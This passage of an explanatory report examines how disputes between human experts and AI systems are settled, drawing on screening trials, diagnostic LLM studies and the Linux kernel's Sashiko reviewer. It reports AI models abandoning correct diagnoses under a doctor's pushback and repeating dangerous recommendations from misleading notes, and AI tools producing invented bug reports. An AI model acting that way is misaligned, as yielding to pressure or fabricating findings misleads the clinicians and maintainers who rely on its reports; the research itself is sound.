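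|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | 34% | 80% |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in most of the disagreements. In every 100 cases, the advised person settled about 17 or 18 disagreements correctly, and the tie-breaker settled about 21 correctly.

The researchers give two reasons why advice underperforms. People can't tell right advice from wrong well enough, and they take too little of it. To separate the two, they borrowed a method from research on perception called signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept, *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, then:

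ability to tell right advice from wrong = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

reluctance to take advice = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Someone who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would score zero on the first measure, and someone who accepted 69% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong would score about 1. Based on the averages in the table, advised people score about 0.43. Tie-breakers score hardly better, at about 0.48, if siding with the AI counts as accepting its advice. The two groups differ much more in reluctance, which is about 0.63 for advised people and −0.31 for tie-breakers. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that the second person helps mainly by having no earlier answer to defend.

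The same table shows that simply accepting the AI's answer would also have been right in 21 of those disagreements per 100 cases. On average, then, the tie-breakers overturned about as many correct AI answers as wrong ones. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the tree on six data sets, only one of which, on deepfake videos, came from an experiment also used in the later paper. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone.

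An organization may still want the tree because the law requires human oversight or because nobody knows how the AI will perform on next year's cases. But the second human does not necessarily make the result more accurate than the AI alone. In the worked example, the tie-breaker has to be right in at least 59% of the disagreements for the tree to match the AI's accuracy. In one of the ten datasets, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87%. By the formula, a tree built from those people and that AI would be right about 69% of the time.

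The "second person" in this research had judged the same case without knowing that anyone disagreed about it, so nobody actually broke a tie. A real tie-breaker usually knows there is a dispute and often knows which side is the machine, and could therefore have the same biases as people who are given advice.

### Who should break the tie

In five of the studies, the same people judged cases with and without AI advice, so the researchers could sort these people into thirds by their accuracy without it. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the weakest first judges did 17 points better than they had with AI advice, and the strongest did 5.6 points better. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, every group did one to three points worse than with advice. A senior expert's time is therefore best spent breaking ties, since most cases don't need a tie-breaker.

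The data contained no ranks, though. A junior doctor breaking a tie between the software and the head of her department may hesitate to reject her superior's answer. If the senior expert judges first, the organization should hide that expert's name from the tie-breaker.

The AI's threshold determines which mistakes the tree makes. If the AI flagged every case, the tree would flag any case that either human flagged. If the AI flagged nothing, the tree would flag only the cases that both humans flagged. These extremes match two of the rules described earlier, under which either party can stop an item or both must flag it. A threshold in between allows a compromise that two people can't reach by either rule, and an organization can adjust the threshold to how harmful a miss is.

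### How screening panels treat the software's findings

Breast screening has used something like the tree for years, with a panel or a pair of senior readers settling disagreements. These arbitrators know there is a dispute, so their decisions show how tie-breakers behave in practice.

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system independently read scans from 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. Dembrower and colleagues broke down the results by who had flagged the scan.

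| Who flagged the scan | Women flagged | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women it recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI as in those flagged by one radiologist. The pattern was similar when two readers agreed. These results are consistent with the panel demanding stronger evidence before accepting the AI's findings, and so dismissing too many of them.

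This doesn't prove that the panel dismissed too many of the AI's flags, because the percentages in the last column describe only the women it recalled. Suppose the AI flagged a few obvious cancers and a great many harmless marks, while most of the radiologists' flags were borderline. A panel that applied the same standard to both would recall few of the AI's cases, find cancer in many of them, and miss no cancers. To find out whether the panel was too dismissive, one would need to know how many of the 1,800 women it sent home after an AI-only flag had cancer, and they did not have biopsies.

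The table also shows that the trial found cancer in about 0.5% of women flagged by a single radiologist, 1.4% of those flagged by two radiologists, and 9.7% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. These figures are minimums, but they are consistent with radiologists sharing many of their false alarms with each other and fewer with the AI. Even so, the panel recalled a larger share of the women flagged by two radiologists than of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI.

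A German program offers a partial check on the Swedish result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of different software as a third independent reader for 15,356 women. The consensus panel consisted of the two radiologists who had read the scan and a program director. When only the AI had flagged a scan, two of the three panel members had already cleared it, so they were not neutral. The panel still recalled many more of these women than the Swedish panel did. By subtraction from the published totals, the AI alone flagged 861 women, the panel recalled 149 of them, and 10 had cancer.

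For every 1,000 AI-only flags, the Swedish panel recalled 46 women and found 10 cancers, while the German panel recalled 173 and found 12. Recalling almost four times as many women seems to have yielded few extra cancers, which suggests that the Swedish panel was not dismissing many cancers. This is only weak evidence, because the two programs used different software and screened different women.

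The 10 extra cancers the German software found may also matter less than you would expect from their number. Nine were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. With so few cases, this difference could be chance, but it is a reason to judge a tie-break procedure by more than the number of cancers found.

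### Following up the findings that arbitrators rejected

The best evidence on dismissed findings comes from a British breast screening study, because the researchers knew what later happened to the women. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past scans of 45,602 women from two London screening centers, with 39 months of follow-up. They kept the first radiologist's original decision, replaced the second reader with Google's software, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs under each center's usual rules. For comparison, the same readers also arbitrated the cases in which both original readers had been human.

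Before arbitration, the version with AI flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors had originally diagnosed only later, either between screenings or at the next one. Two human readers had flagged about 14%. The arbitrators removed most of the AI's advantage, leaving the figures at about 8% with AI and 6% with two human readers.

The arbitrators overruled the software in 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who did not, so about 3.9% of the overruled cases were cancers. If a missed cancer is 20 times as harmful as a needless recall, the break-even rate is a little under 5%, and the arbitrators were right, on average, to overrule. If it is 30 times as harmful, the break-even rate is about 3%, and they were wrong.

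But the software had not located all 93 cancers. It marks areas as suspicious, and the researchers could compare these marks with the cancer's location in 84 of the women. In 36 of them, every mark was in the wrong place, so a radiologist who saw nothing in the marked areas was right about those areas, even though the woman had cancer. If we count only cases where the software marked the cancer itself, about 2% of the overruled findings were correct.

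The arbitrators were very good at recognizing cancers that the original radiologists had also found, and dismissed only about 7% of those that reached them. They did much worse on cancers that doctors diagnosed later. The first reader or the software had flagged 124 of these, and the arbitrators recalled 31 (both counts are calculated from the published percentages). They dismissed the other three-quarters, nearly the same share as they did of the software's false alarms (74%). For this group of cancers, the arbitrators seem to have had almost no ability to tell a correct early warning from a false one.

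One possible reason is that the arbitrators could consult earlier mammograms, which the software did not use. Three-quarters of the 93 overruled cancers had an earlier mammogram, against half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI version. A radiologist who sees that a spot hasn't changed in three years has a good reason to dismiss it, like someone who knows about the broken leg in Meehl's example, but in these cases that reason would have been misleading. An expert's extra information can therefore lead to mistakes, though earlier scans may also have helped with many of the 2,307 correct dismissals.

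The arbitrators could also see which opinion came from the software, because its marks were on the images and the human reader's opinion was on paper. A screening program could copy both opinions onto the same form and, in a random sample of disputes, hide which was which. If arbitrators accepted more of the software's findings when the source was hidden, and follow-up confirmed the extra findings, that would prove that knowing the source had led arbitrators to reject correct findings, which the Swedish figures can't prove.

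Arbitration also adds work. With the software as second reader, the number of ordinary human readings fell by 46%, allowing for scans that the software couldn't process. But arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the center that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the center that arbitrates every recall. The researchers estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first center and 44% at the second, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five readings. More of the remaining work would fall to the arbitrators, who are often the hardest people to replace. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on old records may underestimate the arbitration workload.

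### When the expert influences the software

People often include the expert's opinion when they ask a language model for a second one, so the model's answer may partly copy the expert's. Software that reads scans doesn't receive the radiologist's opinion.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed difficult cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some doctors consulted the AI from the start. Others wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the AI with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers still appeared to influence it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it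 had not.

Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. The trial can't show whether independent judgments would have worked better than either approach, because the AI influenced the doctor from the start in the first group and the doctor influenced the AI in the second.

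Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) then measured the effect directly in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested 21 versions of eight AI models on 61 published cases. The versions differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. They gave each model the case alone, then with notes from an expert whose list of possible diagnoses included the right one, and then with notes from a doctor who had not thought of it. Each time, they told the model to do its own analysis.

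When the models had the expert's notes, they listed the right diagnosis more often, by 20 percentage points on average. Some of this gain was probably copying, since the notes contained the answer. When they had the misleading notes, they listed it less often, by 5 points on average, but the drop varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 30 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

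The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, which doctors had rated by severity. In 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated at least once 78% of the recommendations that could have killed the patient, compared with an average of 32% across all the models. Keeping only the steps that a model recommended in more than half of its runs cut that average to 5%, while preserving 73% of the helpful steps from the expert's notes.

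The researchers also had a simulated doctor argue with the models. GPT-4o switched every time when its diagnosis was wrong and the doctor argued for the right one, but it also switched 97% of the time when its diagnosis was right and the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. An expert who persuades such a model to withdraw a finding has learned almost nothing about who was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched less often, about 27% of the time when they were wrong and 6% or 7% when they were right. When one of them did switch, the odds that the doctor was right rose roughly fourfold.

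These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist influence better. The simplest precaution, which takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on the model, is to have the AI answer before it sees the clinician's answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" workflow for easily influenced models. Where that isn't possible, it helps to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this restored most or all of the accuracy lost to the misleading notes and kept the benefit of the expert's notes. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

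An automated reviewer of a report or a safety assessment has to see the expert's reasoning, because that is what it is reviewing. An organization can still withhold the author's name and rank, any earlier approval of the work, and any reply to an earlier finding. If the organization reruns the review with a fact that only the expert knew, it should add that fact without the expert's conclusion.

### When the combination does worse than one party alone

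Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested whether a person and an AI system together do at least as well as the better of the two alone. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured how people, an AI system and the two together performed on the same task. They expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results could be compared across tasks.

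On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, experts who are weaker at a task would be less able to use the AI's advice, although they need it more.

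In more than 95% of the combinations, a human made the decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about tie-breaks. The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when people chose between set options, as a radiologist or manager does when accepting or rejecting a finding. They did somewhat better when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

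In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the pooled results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind those results included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical participant judged 30 cases in a single session and never found out how often the AI had been right.

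Experiments with this feedback had somewhat better results, and the difference was clearest when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for this estimate includes no gain. Explanations may help only people who have had a chance to learn which kinds accompany wrong answers.

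None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences could account for the result. Such feedback is also hard to get where disputes matter most. In British breast screening, if a radiologist wrongly dismisses the software's finding, the mistake may go undiscovered until the woman's next mammogram three years later.

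## Resolving disputes in code review

A programmer who doubts an automated reviewer's finding can sometimes check it in minutes by running the code. This makes code review one of the easiest places to settle a dispute between an expert and software. Yet in 2026, Linux kernel developers argued for months over a new automated reviewer, more about who had to spend time answering its findings than about whether particular findings were correct.

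### What a test can settle

Suppose an automated reviewer reports that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. Anyone can check this by writing a short test, which programmers call a *reproduction*, that passes the function an empty list. If the program crashes, the finding is correct, no matter how senior the person who wrote the function is.

Programs called fuzzers try huge numbers of semi-random inputs until something crashes, so nobody has to guess the right input. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* shows how an AI model can direct this work. Syzbot, a service that fuzzes the Linux kernel, uses a model to assess whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) alters the kernel's behavior enough to be worth fuzzing. In one case, the model classified a patch as worth fuzzing because it added a check to the code for reading directories. If the model is wrong, the fuzzer wastes some computer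 time, but no developer has to refute an argument.

A failed reproduction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose 50 of 100 findings are correct. Developers try to reproduce all 100 and succeed with 30, all of them real bugs. The other 70 include 20 real bugs, so a finding that nobody could reproduce still has a 29% chance of being correct.

Timing faults are the hardest to settle by testing. They occur when two processors use the same data in an unlucky order, which may happen very rarely. If a fault appears once in 10,000 runs, a developer who runs the program 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Arguing from the code is usually quicker. The reviewer writes down the exact order of events that would cause the fault, and the author either points to a lock that prevents that order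 or fails to find one. A formal proof can sometimes rule out every bad order, but only for properties that somebody has stated precisely.

Tests can't show whether a function should be split in two, whether a design will be hard to maintain, or whether a real bug is worth fixing today, so someone needs the authority to decide. Neowin's *Linus Torvalds loses patience with AI generated code fixes* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say over the kernel, complained about trivial AI-prompted fixes arriving late in a release cycle and told developers to check whether each fix could wait for the next release.

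### True bugs that experts dismissed

Programmers were rejecting correct findings from automated tools long before AI models reviewed code. Coverity sold a static analysis tool, which looks for bugs in code without running it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, a 2010 article by the tool's developers, describes customers who insisted that real bugs were false alarms. One programmer wrongly claimed that C allows a program to write one position past the end of an array, and ended the argument by proposing to "agree to disagree".

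More often, people called a bug false because they didn't understand the report. Coverity's developers described a vicious cycle in which false alarms lower trust, and people who distrust the tool dismiss complicated true bugs, which makes the tool look even less reliable. For many years the company gave up on checks for timing faults because it found these faults easier to detect than to explain.

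In *Everyone insane or what?* (pbonzini, 2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a reader's summary of an article gives Coverity's rule of thumb for false alarms. The company considered a rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. The first few reports mattered most, because customers who saw bad ones rejected the tool.

Google judged reports from its static analysis tools by whether developers acted on them rather than whether they were correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an "effective" false alarm as any report that developers saw and did not act on. This includes reports of real bugs that developers failed to understand, but excludes mistaken reports that led someone to tidy the code. Programmers could click "Not useful" on a finding, and Google could switch off a check if the rate of these clicks went above 10%.

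Developers' reactions to a check's findings are a good way to decide whether the check deserves their attention, but they don't reliably show who was right. If those reactions are treated as ground truth, a tool will look very bad when an expert dismisses every correct finding.

### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Linux kernel developers email their patches to public mailing lists, and the maintainers of each part of the kernel, or *subsystem*, decide which to accept. On March 17, 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced an AI system that would review every patch sent to the main list and several others. The system uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Google, where Roman Gushchin works, pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project.

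The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* divides a review into 11 stages, according to the project's documentation. The first looks for flaws in the patch's overall design, and the second compares the code with the author's description of it. The next five look for mistakes in execution order, memory handling, locking, security and hardware control. Stage 8 merges duplicate concerns. Stage 9 compares the remaining concerns with those dismissed earlier and keeps only the ones that survive a check against the code. Stage 10 tries to verify each concern and rates its severity, and stage 11 writes a polite email.

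Sashiko therefore settles some disagreements internally before a developer sees anything. But if one model runs every stage, the later stages may repeat the mistakes of the earlier ones. The output also varies, so a second review of the same patch may find different bugs or none.

### The proposal that authors must answer

Two days after the announcement, Lorenzo Stoakes of Oracle, a maintainer of the kernel's memory-management code, posted nine patches to simplify a single function. The discussion under *mm/huge_memory* (Stoakes, 2026) soon became an argument about Sashiko. Andrew Morton, who oversees memory management, complained of merging patches only for Sashiko to report possible problems half a day later. Morton first suggested waiting a day or two so that authors could read the AI review, but on March 21 planned to accept nothing "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly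 refuted". Patches that Sashiko had failed to load would also have to wait.

Stoakes had just worked a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches. Sashiko couldn't load two of them, although both worked with the memory-management code they were meant for. Stoakes estimated that about half of Sashiko's individual comments were valid, and that the others could be badly wrong or irrelevant and take a lot of time to decode. Software can also produce comments indefinitely, and the people who must read them can't keep up.

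In a later message, Stoakes raised problems that a lower false-alarm rate would not fix. A newcomer might keep rewriting a sound patch to satisfy invented complaints until a maintainer told them to stop. Sashiko might contradict a maintainer. Each run might raise new questions, so a patch might never be finished. Some findings were so complicated that only an overworked expert could tell whether they mattered.

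Replying to another critic, Morton (2026) argued that the first rule is "don't add bugs". Morton also argued that if half of Sashiko's findings were correct, that was plenty to justify checking them, and that merging less code with fewer bugs would be a good trade.

If half the findings are correct, the earlier formula for when to investigate clearly supports Morton's position when the finding is a possible memory corruption, since the kernel runs on a vast number of machines, but it doesn't support requiring a reply about a misspelled comment. The formula also includes the work that people put off while they investigate, and Stoakes's best point was that much of the checking would fall to maintainers who were already short of time for human review.

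Pedro Falcato, another developer, found it almost insulting that the subsystem did not require review by human experts but would now require authors to satisfy an AI. Morton replied that very little unreviewed code got through, apart from a few special cases. Mike Rapoport then posted figures for memory-management changes, excluding one of those special cases. The share with no sign of human review was 24% in kernel version 6.10 and 40% in version 6.15. Someone may have read those changes without recording it, but the figures partly support Falcato's complaint.

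Gushchin did not support Morton's full rule. Gushchin thought it was reasonable to demand answers to critical and high-severity findings, but not to every comment, because Sashiko's output changes from run to run. Stoakes proposed that each area's maintainers decide which findings mattered, considering only critical and high-severity ones that were valid and didn't take too long to check. The two were fairly close by then. Both versions depend on Sashiko's severity ratings, though, so a serious bug that Sashiko rated as minor might get no attention.

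### Can software approve a patch?

The next dispute was over "Reviewed-by" tags, which Sashiko began sending in May 2026 for patches in which it had found no problems. The kernel's rules define this tag as a reviewer's statement of opinion that a patch is appropriate and has no serious known problems. In *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), the maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski objected that a tool is not a person and can't state an opinion. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, asked where the rules forbade a tool from giving the tag, and said he trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones.

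Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the rule, said that everyone who agreed to it had human reviewers in mind. Konstantin Ryabitsev gave a more practical reason. A person who adds the tag accepts responsibility for the change, and much of the kernel's software automatically copies that person on later messages about the code, which is useless if the address reaches no developer. Jani Nikula added that parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to be involved in a change and use the tag as one way to record this.

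Gushchin had only wanted to tell maintainers that a review had finished without findings. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suggested writing this as ordinary text that the project's tools would not parse as a tag. Gushchin agreed and paused the tags.

This seems the right result even if Sashiko is a better reviewer than many people, because its all-clear is fairly weak evidence. Suppose one patch in ten has a bug, and Sashiko flags 54% of the buggy patches and flags nothing in 80% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 patches, it would clear 46 buggy ones and 720 sound ones, so a cleared patch would still have a 6% chance of containing a bug, down from 10% before the review. A maintainer who treated the all-clear as a completed review might skip the human reading that would have found the bug.

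### Why the figures differ

People on both sides quoted figures for Sashiko's accuracy that count different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the figures.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | 53.6% found | Known bugs that Sashiko detected |
| Linux Foundation | Under 20% false | Findings, from limited manual checks |
| Roeck | 80–90% correct | Findings that Roeck had seen |
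| Stoakes | About 50% correct | Individual comments on memory management |
| Morton's replies, as Stoakes counted them | 63% useful | Reviews with at least one correct comment |
| Kozlowski | 80–90% false | Findings that Kozlowski had seen |

Gushchin's team ran Sashiko on the changes that had introduced 1,000 recently fixed bugs, and it detected 53.6% of the bugs. This figure doesn't measure false alarms. The documentation describes the result as "in some sense" above human level because human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs. But selecting only bugs that people missed guarantees people a score of zero, so a fair comparison would also include the bugs that human reviewers caught before the code was accepted. The result still shows that Sashiko can add a lot to human review, especially since Gushchin thinks some of these bugs are nearly impossible to find by reading code.

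The 63% comes from Morton's attempt to settle the argument with data. He searched for emails in which he had mentioned Sashiko to patch authors. In 22 cases the authors replied that their patches needed changes, in two they said no changes were needed, and one reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Morton called this a really high hit rate. Stoakes added ten unanswered emails to the total, which gives 22 out of 35, and pointed out that a review counts as a success even if only one of its comments is correct.

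We can roughly convert one measure into the other. If a review has *n* comments and each has an independent chance *v* of being correct, then:

chance of at least one correct comment = 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*

Exelbierd (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, extracted 466 findings from the 204 Sashiko memory-management reviews that had full text, or about 2.3 per review. With that many comments, Morton's success rate of 22 out of 35 means that about 35% of comments are correct. Leaving out the unanswered emails raises the success rate to 22 out of 25 and the share of correct comments to about 60%. Stoakes's estimate of 50% lies between the two, so Morton's data are compatible with it. The calculation assumes that every change an author agreed to make was needed, though some authors may have agreed just to get their patches accepted.

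People also disagree about what makes a finding false. The documentation places most of Sashiko's false alarms in a gray zone, and Gushchin wrote at the launch that the tool was rarely completely wrong but could nitpick. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 50 are worth acting on, 35 are accurate but trivial, and 15 are wrong. The false-alarm rate is 15% if we count only the wrong comments, and 50% by Google's definition if developers also ignore the trivial ones. Differing definitions can't fully explain the disagreement, because Stoakes complained of comments that were simply wrong.

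Roeck and Kozlowski gave nearly opposite estimates, but neither published a count, and they maintain different parts of the kernel. Another maintainer in the thread found Sashiko's comments very decent on C code but not quite as good on Rust, a newer language in the kernel. Kozlowski had also stopped reading Sashiko's emails by then, a reaction familiar to Coverity's developers, so later improvements would not have changed the estimate.

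To find out who is right, developers who know the code would have to check a random sample of comments from each subsystem, ideally by reproducing the reported bugs. Gushchin asked for something similar at the launch, a set of changes known to be free of bugs, on which any complaint would be a false alarm. Gushchin and Stoakes later joked that perfect changes may not exist (Gushchin, 2026).

### Old bugs and the ext4 trial

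Some correct findings are unwelcome because they concern somebody else's mistake. Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it also reports bugs that predate the patch. Exelbierd sorted the 466 findings by searching for telltale phrases and found that 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% concerned its interaction with existing code, and 9% concerned older bugs. The older bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews and took up an average of 28% of the text in those reviews. Readers of LWN's note on Exelbierd's analysis (2026) pointed out that the phrase search misses older bugs that Sashiko doesn't label as old, so the true share is probably higher.

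Theodore Tso maintains ext4, a widely used Linux file system. In a message about *ext4* patches (2026), he told authors that they could ignore complaints about older bugs, though it was better to fix them in a later patch or leave a note in the code. He also asked Sashiko's developers to give each finding its own web address, so that a note could link to it and Sashiko could avoid repeating it.

At first, Sashiko sent its ext4 reviews only to Tso and the author of the patch. Tso planned to copy in the whole mailing list once there were fewer false alarms. By May 17, Tso (2026) had reported that people were satisfied with the false-alarm rate, despite some reservations, and that the ext4 developers would ask for the reviews to go to the list.

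The trial didn't measure accuracy, so it can't settle the argument over percentages. But the ext4 developers saw the reviews before deciding how much authority to give them, whereas Morton announced a requirement four days after Sashiko's launch. The developers' satisfaction is only modest evidence that the reviews were good, because people may judge a tool more favorably when they have some control over it, as in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments.

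### Torvalds's intervention and what followed

In July 2026 the developer Laurent Pinchart suggested that someone sort through Sashiko's comments before authors received them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, Gushchin replied that this would make the tool less useful and called Pinchart's position quite anti-LLM. Torvalds then wrote, in a message quoted by Willison (2026), that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who disliked this could start their own version or leave. He said that AI was clearly useful and noted that Sashiko kept finding embarrassing bugs.

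Torvalds ruled on whether developers may use AI, not on whether authors must answer its comments. The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork* reports that he also said nobody is forced to use AI. Pinchart's proposal had a practical problem because the people qualified to sort the comments are the maintainers, who are already short of time. Sending authors only the severe findings would protect them with less effort.

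As of December 2026, Sashiko remains part of kernel development, and each subsystem chooses how to use it. Tom's Hardware describes its reviews as opt-in for each mailing list, and Sashiko only comments, so it can't accept or block a patch. Its use has grown anyway. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, announced in August that Meta was providing enough AI access to run several leading models on each patch, partly to filter out invented findings. Because models often make the same mistakes, this will remove fewer invented findings than independent reviewers would. In October, leading maintainers decided to stop requiring authors to label patches written with AI help.

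AI now writes many fixes as well as reporting problems. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that a November test version of the kernel contained many AI-assisted fixes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in the BPF subsystem. A proposed fix is easier to judge than a complaint alone, because a maintainer can run the tests with and without it, but someone still has to review it. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that review, not writing code, has always limited how fast large open-source projects move.

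### Vulnerability reports from strangers

Sashiko's critics at least knew who ran it and could ask for changes. Open-source projects also receive AI-written reports of security flaws from strangers, some of whom hope for a reward. Maintainers can't safely ignore these reports, because a real flaw could let attackers into users' computers.

The best-known case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At one hour per person, the team would spend about 70 hours for every real vulnerability. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports to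 remove the incentive to submit careless ones.

A convincing report takes almost no effort to generate but hours to refute. A working reproduction largely corrects this imbalance, because the reporter has to get it working while the maintainer only has to run it, preferably on an isolated machine. Many reports therefore now need one to get a maintainer's attention. In early 2026, Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. It reported that small test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed fixes were what made its findings credible to Mozilla, which develops Firefox.

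The maintainer must run the test personally, since an AI model can invent a test's output as easily as it invents a bug. The maintainer should also check that the test uses the program in a way that an attacker could. If a function crashes when a test passes it nonsense input, that isn't a vulnerability unless a real program could pass it that input.

A strict demand for reproductions would also turn away some good findings. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of possible defects found with AI tools, which led its developers to make about 50 fixes. Most of these fixed ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. A project could reasonably require a reproduction before it treats a stranger's report as an emergency, and put reports without one in an ordinary queue.

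Better reports don't solve the problem of volume, because if a hundred people send reproducible bugs, maintainers still have to decide which to fix first. According to a headline published alongside *Linus Torvalds to 'start being more hardnosed' about 'pointless pull requests'*, Torvalds said that AI-powered bug hunters had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

### Who must answer, and who may close a finding

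A patch's author should be the first to answer the automated reviewer's findings, because they know the code best and can often fix a real bug before anyone else spends time on it. But if authors had to answer every finding, the software could create unlimited work for them. A sensible rule would require answers only to serious findings about the code that the patch changes, from one review of each version. If a second run produces a new finding about unchanged code, the author should have to answer it only if it is serious.

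In a second post, Exelbierd argues that developers should be free to dismiss an AI finding that seems wrong without having to prove it, because arguing with a colleague can teach both people something, but a developer who refutes an AI finding gains little and the AI does not learn from it. Some developers disagree that they gain little. In *Neat* (calvinowens, 2026), one describes rejecting false alarms as a productive learning exercise, but accepts that someone under time pressure might see it differently.

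Exelbierd's rule would work well for minor comments, but Coverity's experience is a strong argument against using it for serious ones. Programmers' instincts failed most often on complicated bugs, where an extra reviewer is most useful. An author who wants to dismiss a warning about possible memory corruption should have to show why the corruption can't happen.

| Finding | What counts as an answer | Who may close it |
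|---|---|---|
| Possible crash, memory corruption or security flaw | A fix, or the check in the code that prevents it | A maintainer who did not write the patch |
| Possible timing fault | A fix, or the lock that rules out the reported order of events | A maintainer who knows the locking rules |
| Older bug near the patch | A separate report or a note in the code | The subsystem's maintainer |
| Design or style | A short reason, if the maintainer asks for one | The subsystem's maintainer |
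| Minor comment | None | The author |

"I couldn't reproduce it" is not in the table, because a real bug can easily fail to appear in a few attempts. It becomes a good answer if the maintainer tried a reproduction supplied by the reviewer and it didn't work. For a serious finding, the reviewer should name the lines involved and the conditions that trigger the fault, and a maintainer may send the finding back if it includes neither.

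During the argument, Morton asked whether Sashiko could read an author's justification in the next version of a patch and drop the finding. This would save time on minor findings. For serious ones, a person should decide, because the experiments with simulated doctors found that some AI models abandon a correct answer as readily as a wrong one when somebody argues with them. The author can put the justification in a comment beside the disputed code, where the maintainer can check it and later developers will see it before they change the lock or check that the justification depends on.

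## Recording overrides and measuring whether they help

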